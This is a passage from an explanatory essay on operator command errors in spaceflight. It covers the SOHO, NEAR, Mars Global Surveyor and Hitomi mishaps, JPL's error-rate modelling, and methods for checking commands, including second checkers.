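Part of the reason was that the team had taken a similar shortcut out of safe mode in March 1998. It sent SOHO straight back into safe mode, but that recovery ended well, and the board thought it gave the team false confidence. The team also had a timetable to return to. One of the few people who understood the spacecraft in depth spent part of the emergency on the simulator discrepancy and on a request to adjust an instrument's temperature.

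Management oversight was also limited. ESA was responsible for the spacecraft's safety but had only a small support staff at Goddard. NASA's operations director, who was supposed to direct the team's technical work, spent less than a tenth of their time on SOHO, and the post had changed hands three weeks earlier. No manager at either agency had the spacecraft's health as their main duty, and nobody ordered the team to abandon the plan.

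Following the written procedure would have been enough to prevent the loss. It told operators to confirm that gyro A was spinning and to look at the last three frames of telemetry that SOHO had stored before entering safe mode, but they did neither. The old control centre could not display those frames conveniently, a defect reported in 1994 but still not fixed. The new centre could, and the team was there when the first alarm came, but they did not display the frames and moved back to the old centre four minutes later.

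According to the board, checking gyro A at any time during the five hours would have prevented the loss. That is convincing up to the last spin-up, which began at 04:35. It is less clear that waiting would have helped unless the operators used the 48 hours to investigate. Safe mode kept SOHO pointed at the Sun for three hours after the first alarm, but after the second, the spacecraft was rolling and had no working gyro to help it stop.

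A spacecraft in a stable safe mode loses little but observing time while it waits, so its operators have less reason to decide quickly than distant operators usually do. SOHO's operators rushed their decisions to save a few hours of observing, which led to the loss of more than three months of observations.

### Finding SOHO and bringing it back

ESA and Matra Marconi assembled a team within hours and sent a first set of recovery commands the same evening. A station in Madrid picked up a faint signal, but it proved spurious. By 28 June the team had moved to Goddard so that decisions could be made in one place.

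With no telemetry, the team had to work out SOHO's condition from its last few minutes of data. Their models indicated that it would settle into a spin with its solar panels nearly edge-on to the Sun. A spinning body's axis stays fixed in space as it orbits the Sun, so after about 90 days the panels would face the Sun for half of every turn. SOHO would stay near its proper orbit until mid-November and then drift away for good, which left a few weeks in autumn when rescue was possible.

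On 23 July the radio telescope at Arecibo in Puerto Rico sent a radar beam towards SOHO, and an antenna in California received the echo. It showed that the spacecraft was where the team had predicted and was turning about once a minute. Operators had been sending commands for at least twelve hours a day in case SOHO could receive them. On 3 August, after 39 days of silence, ground stations picked up its carrier signal in bursts of two to ten seconds, still without data.

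The operators next had to recharge SOHO's batteries, which were so low that the charger would not stay on. They sent the "charger on" command over and over for ten hours. On 8 August they received seven frames of telemetry, then cut the power again to save the batteries. The batteries gained charge only if everything on board drew less than 67 watts, and telemetry alone took 105, so the team could not receive telemetry while charging them.

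Telemetry showed that at least 48 of some 200 kilograms of fuel had frozen, along with several thrusters and their pipes. The operators began to heat the tank on 12 August. Thawing it took 275 hours of heating, with three breaks to recharge the batteries. To thaw the pipes, they changed the on-board software so that the heaters came on only while the solar panels were in sunlight, and settled on a cycle of two hours of charging and five hours of heating.

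The team spent three weeks preparing to turn SOHO back to the Sun. It compared four methods and chose one that did not need a roll gyro. It broke off a first attempt on 9 September. On 16 September it warmed the thrusters for six hours and tested them. It then slowed the spin in three steps, checking the data for up to an hour before each further step. Finally, it triggered safe mode on purpose, and SOHO locked onto the Sun four minutes later.

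On 22 September, an attempt to bring SOHO out of safe mode failed, and a badly timed command disturbed the data-handling system. The spacecraft returned to normal mode on 25 September, three months after the loss.

The twelve instruments had been exposed to temperatures from about −120 to +100 °C, but Vandenbussche reports that all of them worked as well as before, and some worked better. NASA's *Recovery Updates* (1998) noted one exception in early November, a coronagraph (a telescope that blocks out the Sun's disc) that engineers were still testing.

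The permanent damage was to the gyros, which the 1997 changes were meant to preserve. Two of the three no longer worked, and the last failed on 21 December 1998, sending SOHO back into safe mode. According to ESA's *SOHO in safe mode* (1998), it was gyro B, the one the operators had declared faulty in June. They now had to control the roll from the ground, and the thruster firings disturbed the orbit so much that SOHO used about seven kilograms of fuel a week to correct it. ESA finished new control software that needed no gyro, and by 1 February 1999 SOHO could again manage its wheels and correct its orbit.

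The board recommended that the agencies validate the whole script whenever anyone changed part of it, and settle in advance who decides what to do when a procedure goes wrong. A second board met in December to judge whether SOHO was fit for normal operations. NASA's *SOHO Re-Certification Board Conclusions and Recommendations* (1998) called for more staff and a gradual return to routine work, because the loss of spare gyros had made any future recovery riskier.

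### NEAR: an error in the abort sequence

On 20 December 1998, the day before SOHO's last gyro failed, a faulty recovery put another spacecraft in trouble. NEAR, the Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous mission, was to fire its main engine for 15 minutes to catch up with the asteroid Eros. A signal took nearly 21 minutes each way, too long for its operators at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory to help if the burn failed, so they had stored an abort sequence on board to put NEAR in safe mode.

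The engine shut down within a fraction of a second because starting it had jolted the spacecraft sideways by more than the safety limit allowed. The NEAR Anomaly Review Board's *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (1999) concludes that the jolt was normal and the limit was too low. The engine's only earlier firing, in July 1997, had produced a similar jolt, but nobody had realized that the limit needed to be higher.

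That error should have cost little, since the team had a backup burn ready for the next day. But the abort sequence was faulty too. During a burn, NEAR steered with its larger thrusters, and the sequence should have handed steering back to the reaction wheels. The command to do so was missing. The consequences, as the board reconstructed them, were these:

1. The thrusters swung NEAR towards the Sun at about one degree per second.
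2. The abort sequence cut power to the thrusters. The wheels took over by default but could not stop the turn in time, and NEAR overshot.
3. The computer scheduled a thruster firing to remove the excess spin, after half an hour's warm-up.
4. When that firing ended, the thrusters still had power for a few seconds. The computer, still set to steer with them, used them to turn back to the Sun, and set NEAR spinning again.

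After a second such firing, a backup computer started with the correct default settings. In the board's simulations this ended the trouble fairly quickly, but in flight it continued for hours. NEAR was out of contact for 27 hours, fired its thrusters thousands of times and used 29 kilograms of fuel. The board ran 128 simulations and found 17 software errors, but never fully explained why NEAR took so long to recover. A drop in voltage had switched off the data recorders and erased the best evidence. The missing command therefore accounts for only the start of the tumbling. The board still thought that without this error NEAR could probably have used one of its backup burns and reached Eros on time.

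The abort sequence used in 1997 had contained the command. Nobody could establish when or why it disappeared, though the team had since moved to a new scripting tool and transferred some older scripts by hand. A formal review did not catch the omission. The team ran the burn commands on a simulator built from copies of NEAR's computers, but simulated only a successful burn. When engineers simulated aborted burns afterwards, the fault appeared in every run. The simulator was awkward to use, and operators had learned to ignore its frequent strange results. The system engineer no longer signed every critical script.

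An abort sequence is easy to neglect because it runs only when the machine is already in trouble. SOHO's missing restart command was easy to overlook for the same reason, since the omission had no effect until the spacecraft entered safe mode.

NEAR's operators handled the next two weeks better than SOHO's had handled their five hours. They found the cause of the abort within two days. They first hoped to keep the planned arrival date of 10 January, but SpaceWar reports that they could not finish enough analysis in time to be sure of a safe burn. They gave up that date, photographed Eros as NEAR flew past on 23 December, and fired the engine successfully on 3 January. The burn set NEAR on course to reach Eros in February 2000, thirteen months late and with almost no fuel to spare.

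Operators made errors during the recovery. They overwrote some of the on-board memory that might have explained the long tumble. In February 1999 one of NEAR's computers restarted by itself. The spacecraft dropped into its lowest safe mode because operators had not updated the orbit stored in that computer's permanent memory. In August, when they switched back to that computer, they forgot to activate the new orbit and the spacecraft dropped into the same mode again. The team then stored a rough orbit on board and set the software to use NEAR's last known position if the current orbit expired, so that forgetting an update should no longer trigger that mode.

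## 1991 to 2014: counting command errors and checking commands before sending

Flight teams at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) write an "incident surprise anomaly" report when something on a mission departs from what they expected. By 1991 JPL had fourteen years of these reports, and its staff wanted to know how many of the problems people had caused. For *Analyzing human errors in flight mission operations* (1992), they reviewed 1,580 reports from the two Voyager spacecraft and from Magellan, which mapped Venus by radar. They classed 38% of them, about 600, as human error, including 204 from Magellan.

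The 38% is a share of reported problems, so it doesn't measure how often operators make mistakes. More reliable hardware would raise it even if operators made mistakes just as often. To find an error rate, JPL also had to count the commands it sent without problems.

JPL was already trying to prevent such errors. In 1985, after command problems on Voyager increased, it began to assign engineers to command assurance on its missions. On Voyager, these engineers traced each command from first request to final approval. By 1993 JPL had automated some of this work, including verifying and tracking commands, according to Bruno, Witkowski and colleagues (1993) in *Mission Operations and Command Assurance*. They warned that designers of later systems would have to keep the automation from adding errors.

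After more command errors on Mars Global Surveyor, Stardust, Mars Odyssey and Genesis, JPL reviewed its whole uplink process in 2002 and carried out nine recommendations. NASA's *Uplink Command Errors (A Cornerstone Lesson)* (2005) names two as the most important: giving every command a unique and clear identifier, and regularly training flight teams in command processes. NASA credits the nine recommendations with a lower error rate on later JPL missions, but those missions differed in other ways too, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the review.

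Some of the errors were simple. Twice, a controller for Ulysses, a joint European and American mission to study the Sun, sent a command that had already been sent. NASA's *Duplicate Transmission of Operational Command* (2004) says both duplicates happened because existing procedures were not followed precisely. Its four recommendations amount to checking that the right command is loaded before sending it.

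### What counts as an error

An error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Meshkat and Bryant report that JPL includes lapses in process and files that nobody sent, whether or not they caused harm. *Command Errors* limits the term to cases where the spacecraft rejects the command, enters a fault condition, suffers an adverse effect, or doesn't behave as intended.

The two definitions give different counts. Sending a correct file without a required review is an error only under JPL's definition. Omitting a file also counts only at JPL, because the other definition requires a message. JPL's definition is more useful for prevention because it includes near misses, but it relies on people reporting errors that did no visible harm.

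Operators are often reluctant to report errors. Harris and Simpson's *Human Error and the International Space Station* describes a stigma attached to reporting at the NASA centre in Alabama that runs the station's experiments, where many operators file a report only if a manager asks. Some of their reports end with a promise to pay more attention next time, which does not fix the cause of the error.

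For the station itself, NASA counted 414 errors in 746,790 commands between August 2004 and June 2008, or about one in 1,800. JPL's rates are per file, and a file can hold many commands, so its much higher figure of around one in a hundred is not directly comparable. At the station's rate, a file of 30 commands would have a 1.65% chance of containing an error if the errors were independent. The people who reported the station errors blamed cognitive overload in 22% of cases and lack of time in 21%. They cited training or experience in only 2%, which fits poorly with the 2002 review's emphasis on training. But people may be more willing to report that they were overloaded than that they lacked training or experience.

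### Each file as a trial

In 2014 Meshkat, in *The Art & Science of Managing Command File Errors*, presented a spreadsheet called the Sigma Tool, which calculates how many errors a mission should expect each month. The user enters the number of files and marks each month as high or low in novelty. Novelty is high in the first months of a mission and during unusual operations, such as hitting a comet. The tool treats each file as a trial with the same small probability of error, like the toss of a heavily weighted coin, and high novelty raises that probability by 50%. The number of errors then follows a binomial distribution. For n files, each with probability p of an error:

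expected errors = n × p

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p))

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a team sends 50 files in a month and each file has a 1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. In a month of novel work, the chance per file rises to 1.5%, which raises the expected number of errors to 0.75 and the chance of at least one to 53%.

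The tool also plots levels one, two and three standard deviations above the expected number, so that managers can see whether a bad month is unusual. In the routine month above, the standard deviation is 0.70 and the third level is at 2.6 errors, so three errors would exceed it. Even if nothing had changed, three or more errors would occur about once in 72 months, because the binomial distribution is lopsided when counts are this small. On a bell curve, a result above the third level would occur about once in 740 months. A manager should look into a month with three errors but shouldn't take it as proof that the team has become worse.

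Months without an error prove even less. Meshkat notes that one project's error-free run might be due to how few commands the team sent and how repetitive they were. A team that sends ten files a month, each with a 1% chance of an error, has a 55% chance of going six months without one.

To test the tool, Meshkat compared monthly errors with several other quantities. Errors correlated at 0.57 with the number of files sent and 0.53 with novelty, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. They correlated less with the number of commands (0.31), the number of command blocks (0.30) and the team's general level of activity (0.22). In a regression, all the variables together explained about half of the variation in errors, while the number of files and novelty alone explained about 40%.

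Novelty adds less than its own correlation suggests, because busy months also tend to be novel ones, with a correlation of 0.58. A straight-line fit to Meshkat's correlations explains 33% of the variation with files alone and 39% with novelty added. Chance could account for the unexplained half without any undiscovered causes, since a team that expects an average of half an error a month will have none in some months and two in others.

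The weakest part of the model is its assumption that errors in different files are independent. One wrong value in a shared template could cause errors in five files at once. Meshkat used a chi-squared test to compare the model with the data, sorting the files into those with errors and those without. Such a test can show that the overall error rate is about right, but not whether errors come in clusters.

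Meshkat's second model is a Bayesian network, which links possible causes by conditional probabilities. It includes "soft" factors, such as the operator's skill, the complexity of the work and relations with management, and "hard" ones, such as software, simulators and written procedures. For one project, the model estimated an average error rate of 1.65% per file, with 1.84% early in the mission or during critical events and 0.78% in cruise. These rates are not counts of actual errors. The rate for early and critical periods is 2.4 times the rate in cruise, much larger than the 50% difference in the Sigma Tool.

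Estimates of the effect of unfamiliarity are even higher in other fields. In HEART, a 1986 method for estimating human error, an unfamiliar and rare situation can multiply the chance of an error by up to 17. The figures differ partly because HEART covers a single task at its worst, while the Sigma Tool labels a whole month as novel even though many of that month's files may be routine.

In the network, adversarial management raised the error rate by about 0.4% (apparently percentage points), even in quiet periods. A busy period under cooperative management raised it only slightly more. Making written procedures easier to use gave the largest gain of any single improvement, three times the gain from more faithful hardware simulators. NASA's *Europa Clipper Uses New Software Assurance Process* reports that Dawn, the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and the Mars Science Laboratory used Meshkat's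 findings in operations, and that Europa Clipper, a mission to Jupiter, was the first to apply them during design.

### The command dictionary and flight rules

The quickest checks compare a file's text with the command dictionary, which lists the mission's valid commands and their arguments. Because these checks take little time and seldom raise false alarms, *Command Errors* recommends running them on every file as early as possible.

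The dictionary check can't catch a valid command that the author picked by mistake. Clear identifiers make this mistake less likely, which may be why the 2002 review ranked them so high. Removing commands from the list helps too. After an operator sent an obsolete command to the space station, engineers took the command off the display.

Flight rules cover commands that are dangerous only in certain conditions, and each command must be checked against the conditions expected when it arrives. Suppose an operator wants to send an otherwise harmless instrument command to a spacecraft 20 light-minutes away. Telemetry shows that the memory reserved for that instrument's sequences is empty, but a stored sequence will start there in ten minutes. When the new command arrives, it will collide with that sequence, which usually puts the spacecraft into safe mode. To catch this, the checker has to compare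 the command's arrival time with the schedule of everything already on board.

Such a check often can't establish for certain whether a file is wrong, and where a missed error could end the mission, engineers prefer false alarms. But even a low false alarm rate can make most warnings false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 files are wrong, and a check flags 90% of the wrong files and 5% of the good ones. It will raise 90 true warnings and 495 false ones, so about 85% of warnings will be false. An operator who dismisses every warning will usually be right, so dismissing them can become a habit, as it does for people who approve the actions of AI agents.

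### Simulation and testbeds

Simulation shows what a command file would do. The simplest models add up resources, such as battery charge and memory, while others predict the spacecraft's movements. On large missions, several authors write their parts separately, after agreeing on where the spacecraft will point and how much power each may use. The combination can be wrong even if each part is correct, for instance if two instruments draw their peak power in the same minute. *Command Errors* therefore advises teams to simulate all the parts together at the end.

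A simulator can't reveal an effect that its designers left out, and it tests only the cases that the team runs. NEAR's team ran only the burn that went well. Someone also has to check the output and notice where it differs from the plan. In Meshkat's network, when hardware simulations were inadequate, the chance that they were hard to use was 75%, against 52% for a lack of realism. For software simulations, the figures were 60% and 17%. Engineers tend to work on realism, but more realism won't help much if a simulator is so awkward that people avoid it or ignore its results.

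A testbed is a copy of the spacecraft's computers and some of its other hardware, running the real flight software. It can catch timing errors, as well as software faults that a simplified model would leave out. Because it usually runs no faster than the spacecraft, a team can't run a month of commands on it before every upload. Its starting state can also differ from the spacecraft's, and so can its software if the team hasn't kept it up to date.

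### Reviewers and versions

A human reviewer, unlike software, can consider whether a command file is a good idea, but only with the right information. SOHO's reviewers saw only the names of procedures.

NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after people at JPL noticed a discrepancy during the flight but did not write an incident report. According to Faris (2009), in *Mission Operations Assurance*, the changes in speed that the navigators expected disagreed with those in a file from the spacecraft team. The mission also had no independent assurance function at JPL after launch. JPL now assigns every project an operations assurance manager, who starts before the final readiness tests and stays until the end of the mission. The manager runs the incident reporting system, assesses risks independently and reviews every request to waive a flight rule.

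This manager is meant to be both independent and an essential member of the flight team, but these aims conflict. An outsider may not understand the spacecraft well enough to find an error, and a longtime colleague may share the team's assumptions. Since JPL put the manager on the team, it evidently considers the first danger worse.

Before sending a critical command to an experiment on the space station, the operator asks the payload director for permission, and the payload director asks the station's flight director. The operator then enables the command, selects it, verifies it and sends it. This procedure is good at stopping commands that would interfere with other work, but it is probably less good at stopping a command with a wrong value, since the directors may never see the value.

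Version control ensures that the file the team sends is the one it checked. Software can compute a checksum when the reviewers approve a file and compare it with the checksum of the file in the transmission queue. This would catch an old version sent in place of the corrected one, as happened with Voyager 2 in 2023, but not a fault in the approved version.

Teams also need to know what belongs in a version. NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997) describes a spacecraft with a defective countdown timer. Engineers wrote a software patch for it, but the next software release that operators sent up did not include the patch. The thrusters kept firing after they should have stopped, and the mission ended. An independent timer could have shut them off, but the project had dropped it for lack of resources. The description fits Clementine, an American lunar probe that used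 up its fuel this way in May 1994.

Checked files often need late changes because the spacecraft's predicted state has shifted or the scientists want something else. Repeating every check takes time, so teams are tempted to skip some when the change is small. *Command Errors* accepts this in some cases, provided the person who wrote the file can show that the rest of it is unaffected. It also advises writing files so that the most likely changes stay small. Even a small change can be dangerous, though, as the edit that stopped SOHO's gyro was.

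A safer way to save effort is to reuse command files, validating each one thoroughly once and then sending it many times with lighter checks. TOPEX/Poseidon, an ocean-measuring satellite, needed routine commands several times a day, and its operators took most of them from a library of reusable files. Meshkat's data link novelty to error, and reuse reduces novelty. But each file is safe only under certain conditions, so someone has to record those conditions and check them against the spacecraft's current state before every use.

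### Confirmation of receipt

After sending a command, the operator waits for confirmation. This may mean that the receiver got an undamaged message, or that the computer accepted, started or finished the command. The European standard for command packets, ECSS-E-ST-70-41, defines separate reports for acceptance, start, progress and completion. None of these reports shows that the command was right. For example, "turn completed" confirms that the spacecraft turned by the angle it was given, even if that angle was wrong.

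Confirmation protects against commands lost in transmission and against some duplicates. In a protocol that many space agencies use, each message carries a number, and the receiver accepts only the next number in order. If the ground station repeats a message because no confirmation came, the spacecraft discards the second copy. But if a controller forgets having sent a command and sends it again, the new message has a new number, and the spacecraft accepts it. The Ulysses duplicates were of this kind. The space station's ground software guards against such duplicates by disabling each critical command as soon as it is sent, so an operator must enable it again before repeating it.

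### Verifying a sequence on board

Every check on the ground depends on a prediction of the machine's future state, whereas a program on board can read the actual state. Mussot and colleagues designed an onboard telecommand verifier for observation satellites. It accepts or rejects a whole sequence of commands before any of it runs. They wanted it because they planned to send the satellite short requests, such as "download this picture", and let it expand each one into as many as eleven commands. The expansion depends on what else the satellite is doing, so the ground team can't test every possible result in advance.

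The verifier models each piece of equipment as a finite state machine. The modulator, for example, is off, switching on, on, or switching off. Only a command can move it out of a steady state, and each change takes a known time. Conditions connect the machines. For example, the modulator depends on the amplifier, and the memory output must stay on throughout a download.

The program steps through the sequence on this model. Suppose the amplifier takes three cycles of the computer's clock to come on and the modulator takes two. The sequence switches on the amplifier at cycle 10, so it is ready at 13. If "modulator on" comes at cycle 12, the verifier rejects the sequence. If it comes at 13, the modulator is ready at 15 and a download of 16 cycles can run from then until 31. A "modulator off" at cycle 30 would cut the download short, so the verifier would reject the whole sequence. It also rejects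 a duplicate "modulator on" if the modulator is already on.

Mussot and colleagues want the verifier to be sound, meaning that every sequence it accepts is safe to run, or at least as safe as one prepared on the ground. They also want it to be complete, by which they mean that it should accept as many sequences as possible. A verifier that rejected everything would be sound, but the satellite could never take a picture. Their method generates the program from the formal model, so that engineers can prove that the two agree. A proof gives much stronger assurance than testing, which covers only the cases somebody tried.

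The proof applies only to what is in the model, which includes the time and duration of each command but leaves out other values, such as memory addresses and the direction in which the camera should point. The check would reject a command to take pictures while the satellite faces the Sun, which could damage the camera, but it would accept a correctly timed command to photograph the wrong city. It would also accept an error like the one in Viking 1's battery update.

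### What a second checker adds

The oldest answer to all these gaps is to add another person. Suppose 1% of files are wrong and a checker catches 90% of those. Of 10,000 files, 100 are wrong and 10 get past the checker. If a second checker independently catches 90% of those 10, one gets through. But the errors the first checker missed are likely to be harder to spot, and the second checker may trust the first. If the second checker catches only half of them, five get through, which is half as many as with one checker but five times as many as if the second checker had caught 90%.

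Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem since the 1970s, because multiplying the error rates of several operators gave unrealistically low risks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the word "dependency" for the effect that success or failure in one human action has on later ones. The standard tables are in the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the NRC in 1983. They distinguish five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance of a second failure after a first. For two checkers who would each miss 10% on their own, the formulas give these results:

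| Dependence | Second checker misses, after the first has missed | Wrong files that pass, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.5 |
| Moderate | 23% | 2.3 |
| High | 55% | 5.5 |
| Complete | 100% | 10 |

For routine work, Swain and Guttmann estimate that a checker with written instructions misses one error in ten, and that a second checker misses half of the remaining errors. They give no credit for a third. If a checker has to do something active, such as take a measurement, the estimate falls from one in ten to one in a hundred. These numbers rest largely on expert judgement about power plants, and Swain and Guttmann attach wide margins to them. The levels of dependence are also judgements, and the NRC has since developed a model for identifying the particular mental failures by which one error leads to another.

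Double-checking has been tested in hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check certain drugs. In an Australian trial on geriatric wards, published by Kruse and colleagues in 1992, the error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. The second nurse thus prevented about 29% of the errors, a smaller share than even the pessimistic assumption above.

Whether people catch an error seems to depend a good deal on the kind of error. Douglass and colleagues (2018) had nurses treat a simulated patient and planted two errors in the task. Single nurses noticed a wrong vial 54% of the time, and pairs noticed it every time. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, single nurses noticed in 9% of cases and pairs in only 33%. The trial had just over forty pairs of nurses, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the direction makes sense because spotting a wrong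 vial only requires reading the label, while spotting a wrong dose requires redoing the calculation.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of them, but a second nurse repeated the work independently for only 36 of those, or 1%. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the answer. These primed checks had no measurable effect on errors. Errors were less frequent when nurses chose to double-check doses that didn't require it, though nurses who volunteer for a check may be more careful in general.

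The study provides little evidence about independent checks because there were so few to observe. It does show what tends to happen to a required second check on a busy ward, and flight teams work under similar pressure. An operator who shows a colleague the file and asks whether 12 degrees looks right is running a primed check. In an independent check, the colleague would work out the angle from the observation plan before seeing the file. That would expose both a typing slip and a wrong formula, but it would take nearly as long as writing the command.

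## 2006 and 2016: wrong values that lay unnoticed until an emergency

When a wrong command gets past every check on the ground, operators usually find out soon because the machine does something unexpected. A latent error is a wrong value on board that does no harm until a later event brings it into use, so operators get no such warning. In June 2006 operators sent one to Mars Global Surveyor, a NASA spacecraft that had orbited Mars since 1997, and five months later they lost the spacecraft. In February 2016 operators sent another to Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray satellite, which broke apart in orbit 27 days later. Both uploads damaged settings that the spacecraft needed only in an emergency.

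### Mars Global Surveyor: correcting a harmless difference

Mars Global Surveyor had two redundant control systems, and its operators at Lockheed Martin in Denver meant to keep the settings in both identical. One setting, which needed occasional updates, was the direction the main antenna should point in contingency mode, the spacecraft's form of safe mode.

NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the preliminary report of an internal review board, traces the loss to one of these updates. In September 2005 operators entered the new angle in the two systems at different times and with different precision, as if typing 41.3 in one and 41.32 in the other. The difference had no practical effect, but when the team later read out the whole memory, they noticed the mismatch and set out to correct it.

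The team sent the correction in June 2006 as a direct memory command, which gives an address in the computer's memory and the data to write there. The addresses were wrong, so the data disabled the limits on how far the solar arrays could turn and corrupted the antenna's direction for contingency mode, the setting the team was trying to correct.

For five months the spacecraft worked normally. It did not need the contingency direction for everyday communication, and apparently no command had yet told an array to turn too far. The board's chair, Dolly Perkins, said that nothing obvious between June and November would have led anyone to the mistake, according to Scientific American's *Human Error Caused Mars Global Surveyor Failure*. On 2 November the wrong values finally took effect:

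1. A routine command turned the solar arrays away from the Sun to control their temperature. With the limits disabled, one array ran into its mechanical stop.
2. Fault protection treated this as a jammed array. It switched to the backup drive controller and put the spacecraft in contingency mode.
3. In this attitude one of the two batteries faced the Sun and overheated.
4. The power software took the heat for a sign of overcharging and cut off that battery's charge early on every orbit.
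5. The other battery could not support the whole spacecraft alone, and both ran down, probably within 12 hours.

The antenna was meanwhile pointing away from Earth, so the operators saw only the beginning of what happened. During a 13-minute contact they received a burst of alarms about a stuck array, and telemetry showing that it now turned freely on the backup controller. They saw no sign of immediate danger and called in engineers to investigate. At the next contact, about two hours later, the main receivers found no signal. The team declared an emergency on 4 November, by which time both batteries had probably run down. It later learned that, hours after the first alarms, other ground-station equipment running a pre-programmed observation had recorded a signal too faint for the main receivers.

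The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate. Perkins said they did not require operators to double-check the upload or test its effect on the spacecraft. The board also criticized the design. NASA JPL noted that the programmed safety response did not ensure that the new attitude was thermally safe. A real jam might therefore have overheated the battery too. But if the antenna had pointed at Earth, the operators would have had several hours to see the temperature rising and respond.

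The spacecraft had just entered its fourth extended mission, and NASA had cut its budget and staff, as it usually does on long missions. The board found no direct evidence that the cuts caused the loss, but judged that such cuts can increase risk. That seems fair, because understaffing mostly leads to missed checks, which leave little evidence. The board did find that nobody had assessed the risks of staff turnover and that training was excellent for some positions but uneven overall. It also thought the team should have reviewed the control settings periodically.

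### Hitomi: six wrong signs in a thruster table

The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) launched Hitomi on 17 February 2016. In orbit, the satellite extended a boom with X-ray detectors at its end. This changed its centre of mass and its resistance to turning, so its thrusters needed new settings. According to JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), the agency and the company supporting its operations decided on 25 February to calculate these settings from the thrusters' actual condition in orbit. No plan written before launch included this task, even though the organizations involved had held more than 60 coordination meetings. JAXA and the company did not share details of which values would change or how.

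The settings formed a table with a row for each of four thrusters and a column for each direction of turn, positive and negative, about three axes. Each number helped determine how long a thruster should fire. One software tool calculated the table and put minus signs on the six values for negative turns. A second tool, which prepared the table for the satellite, needed all the values to be positive, so someone had to remove the minus signs by hand. The operator had used the tools before, but never for this task, and did not know that the signs had to be removed. Experienced developers had built both tools for their own testing. There was no manual, and JAXA had provided no training.

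A simplified example from JAXA shows the effect of the signs. Suppose the computer has to turn the satellite in the negative direction about its long axis. With the correct table, it would fire thrusters 2 and 4 for 100 units of time.

| Step | Thruster 1 | Thruster 2 | Thruster 3 | Thruster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing times from the correct table | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Firing times from the wrong table | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
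| Wrong times after subtracting the smallest | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The subtraction in the last row is a normal step that saves fuel by removing firings that would cancel each other out. Here it turned two impossible firing times into two possible ones for the wrong thrusters, 1 and 3, which are the pair for a positive turn. The same happened on the other axes, so the thrusters could speed up a positive rotation but not slow it down.

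A firing time can't be negative, so a check that rejected negative numbers, on the ground or on board, would have caught the error. The normal process also included simulation. One operator asked another aloud to run the simulator but did not make clear that the new thruster values needed testing, and nobody tested them. The company was busy that day, partly because of the unplanned task. JAXA ordered the upload without noticing the omission or making its own final check, and neither organization required anyone to confirm the simulation results before going on. An operator sent the table on 28 February.

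### The false rotation on 26 March

Hitomi normally turned with reaction wheels and used electromagnets, which push against the Earth's magnetic field, to keep the wheels from spinning too fast. It therefore had little need for its thrusters, and the wrong table apparently went unused for nearly four weeks.

At about 03:22 Japanese time on 26 March, Hitomi finished turning towards a distant galaxy, minutes after its last contact with the main station in Japan. The satellite's computer worked out its attitude from gyros and a star tracker, a camera that recognizes stars, and used the star tracker to estimate the gyros' drift. After each turn, the software restarted this estimate in a way that let it jump briefly to a high value, so observations could begin sooner. The star tracker's readings would then bring the estimate back down.

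This time the star tracker locked on at 04:10 and lost its lock almost at once, leaving the drift estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour. The satellite was steady, but the computer calculated that it was rotating and used the wheels to turn it the other way. The star tracker was working again by 04:14, but the software rejected any reading that differed from its own estimate by more than one degree. At 21.7 degrees an hour, the error had passed that limit in less than three minutes, so the software rejected the tracker's correct readings.

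Hitomi also had a Sun sensor that could have exposed the error, but fault protection calculated the Sun's direction from the same wrong estimate. The designers had left the sensor out of this check because it was accurate only within 20 degrees, while the satellite could tilt up to 30 degrees during observations, and they did not want needless safe modes to interrupt the science. They also decided against an automatic alarm for when the software kept rejecting a star tracker's readings. Operators were meant to watch for this in telemetry, but JAXA found that nobody had properly told them how.

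Operators might still have had time to step in. Scientific American's *Software Error Doomed Japanese Hitomi Spacecraft*, published in April 2016, put the thruster firing at about 04:10, when Hitomi was out of contact. In its June report, JAXA estimated that the satellite switched to its thrusters between 10:06 and 10:10, after stations in Spain and Australia had been in contact with it at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52. By the first contact, Hitomi had turned about 36 degrees, and the telemetry showed a wrong attitude and low power. But since 17 March JAXA had used overseas stations only to measure the satellite's distance, and nobody was monitoring the telemetry.

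The electromagnets could not work properly with a wrong attitude estimate, so the wheels spun faster and faster. When they approached their limit, fault protection switched to a safe mode that used the thrusters to find the Sun. This mode also switched to a backup attitude computer, which would probably have cleared the false drift estimate. With a correct thruster table, Hitomi would probably have rotated slowly with its solar panels facing the Sun until operators could intervene.

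Instead, the thrusters made the satellite spin faster. JAXA calculated that the bases of the solar panels would break at about 150 degrees per second and the boom at 90 to 125, depending on the axis. It estimates that the satellite broke up at about 10:37, half an hour after entering safe mode. Trackers found 11 pieces, and JAXA ended its recovery efforts on 28 April.

JAXA also examined why the team had been so vulnerable to mistakes. The team had rehearsed only launch day, the first day of critical operations and normal operations, and it was revising procedures every day. The star tracker had had problems 19 times since launch, but the team began test observations before it had finished adjusting the tracker. The project manager was also responsible for the scientific results, and the design requirements covered observing conditions in much more detail than safety. JAXA has since separated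 project management from responsibility for the science.

### Why emergency settings hide errors

Everyday use tests many of a machine's settings. If an operator sends a camera the wrong exposure time, the error shows in the next picture. But fault protection depends partly on values that normal operation never uses, so months of healthy telemetry are no evidence that those values are right. SOHO's stopped gyro was dangerous for the same reason.

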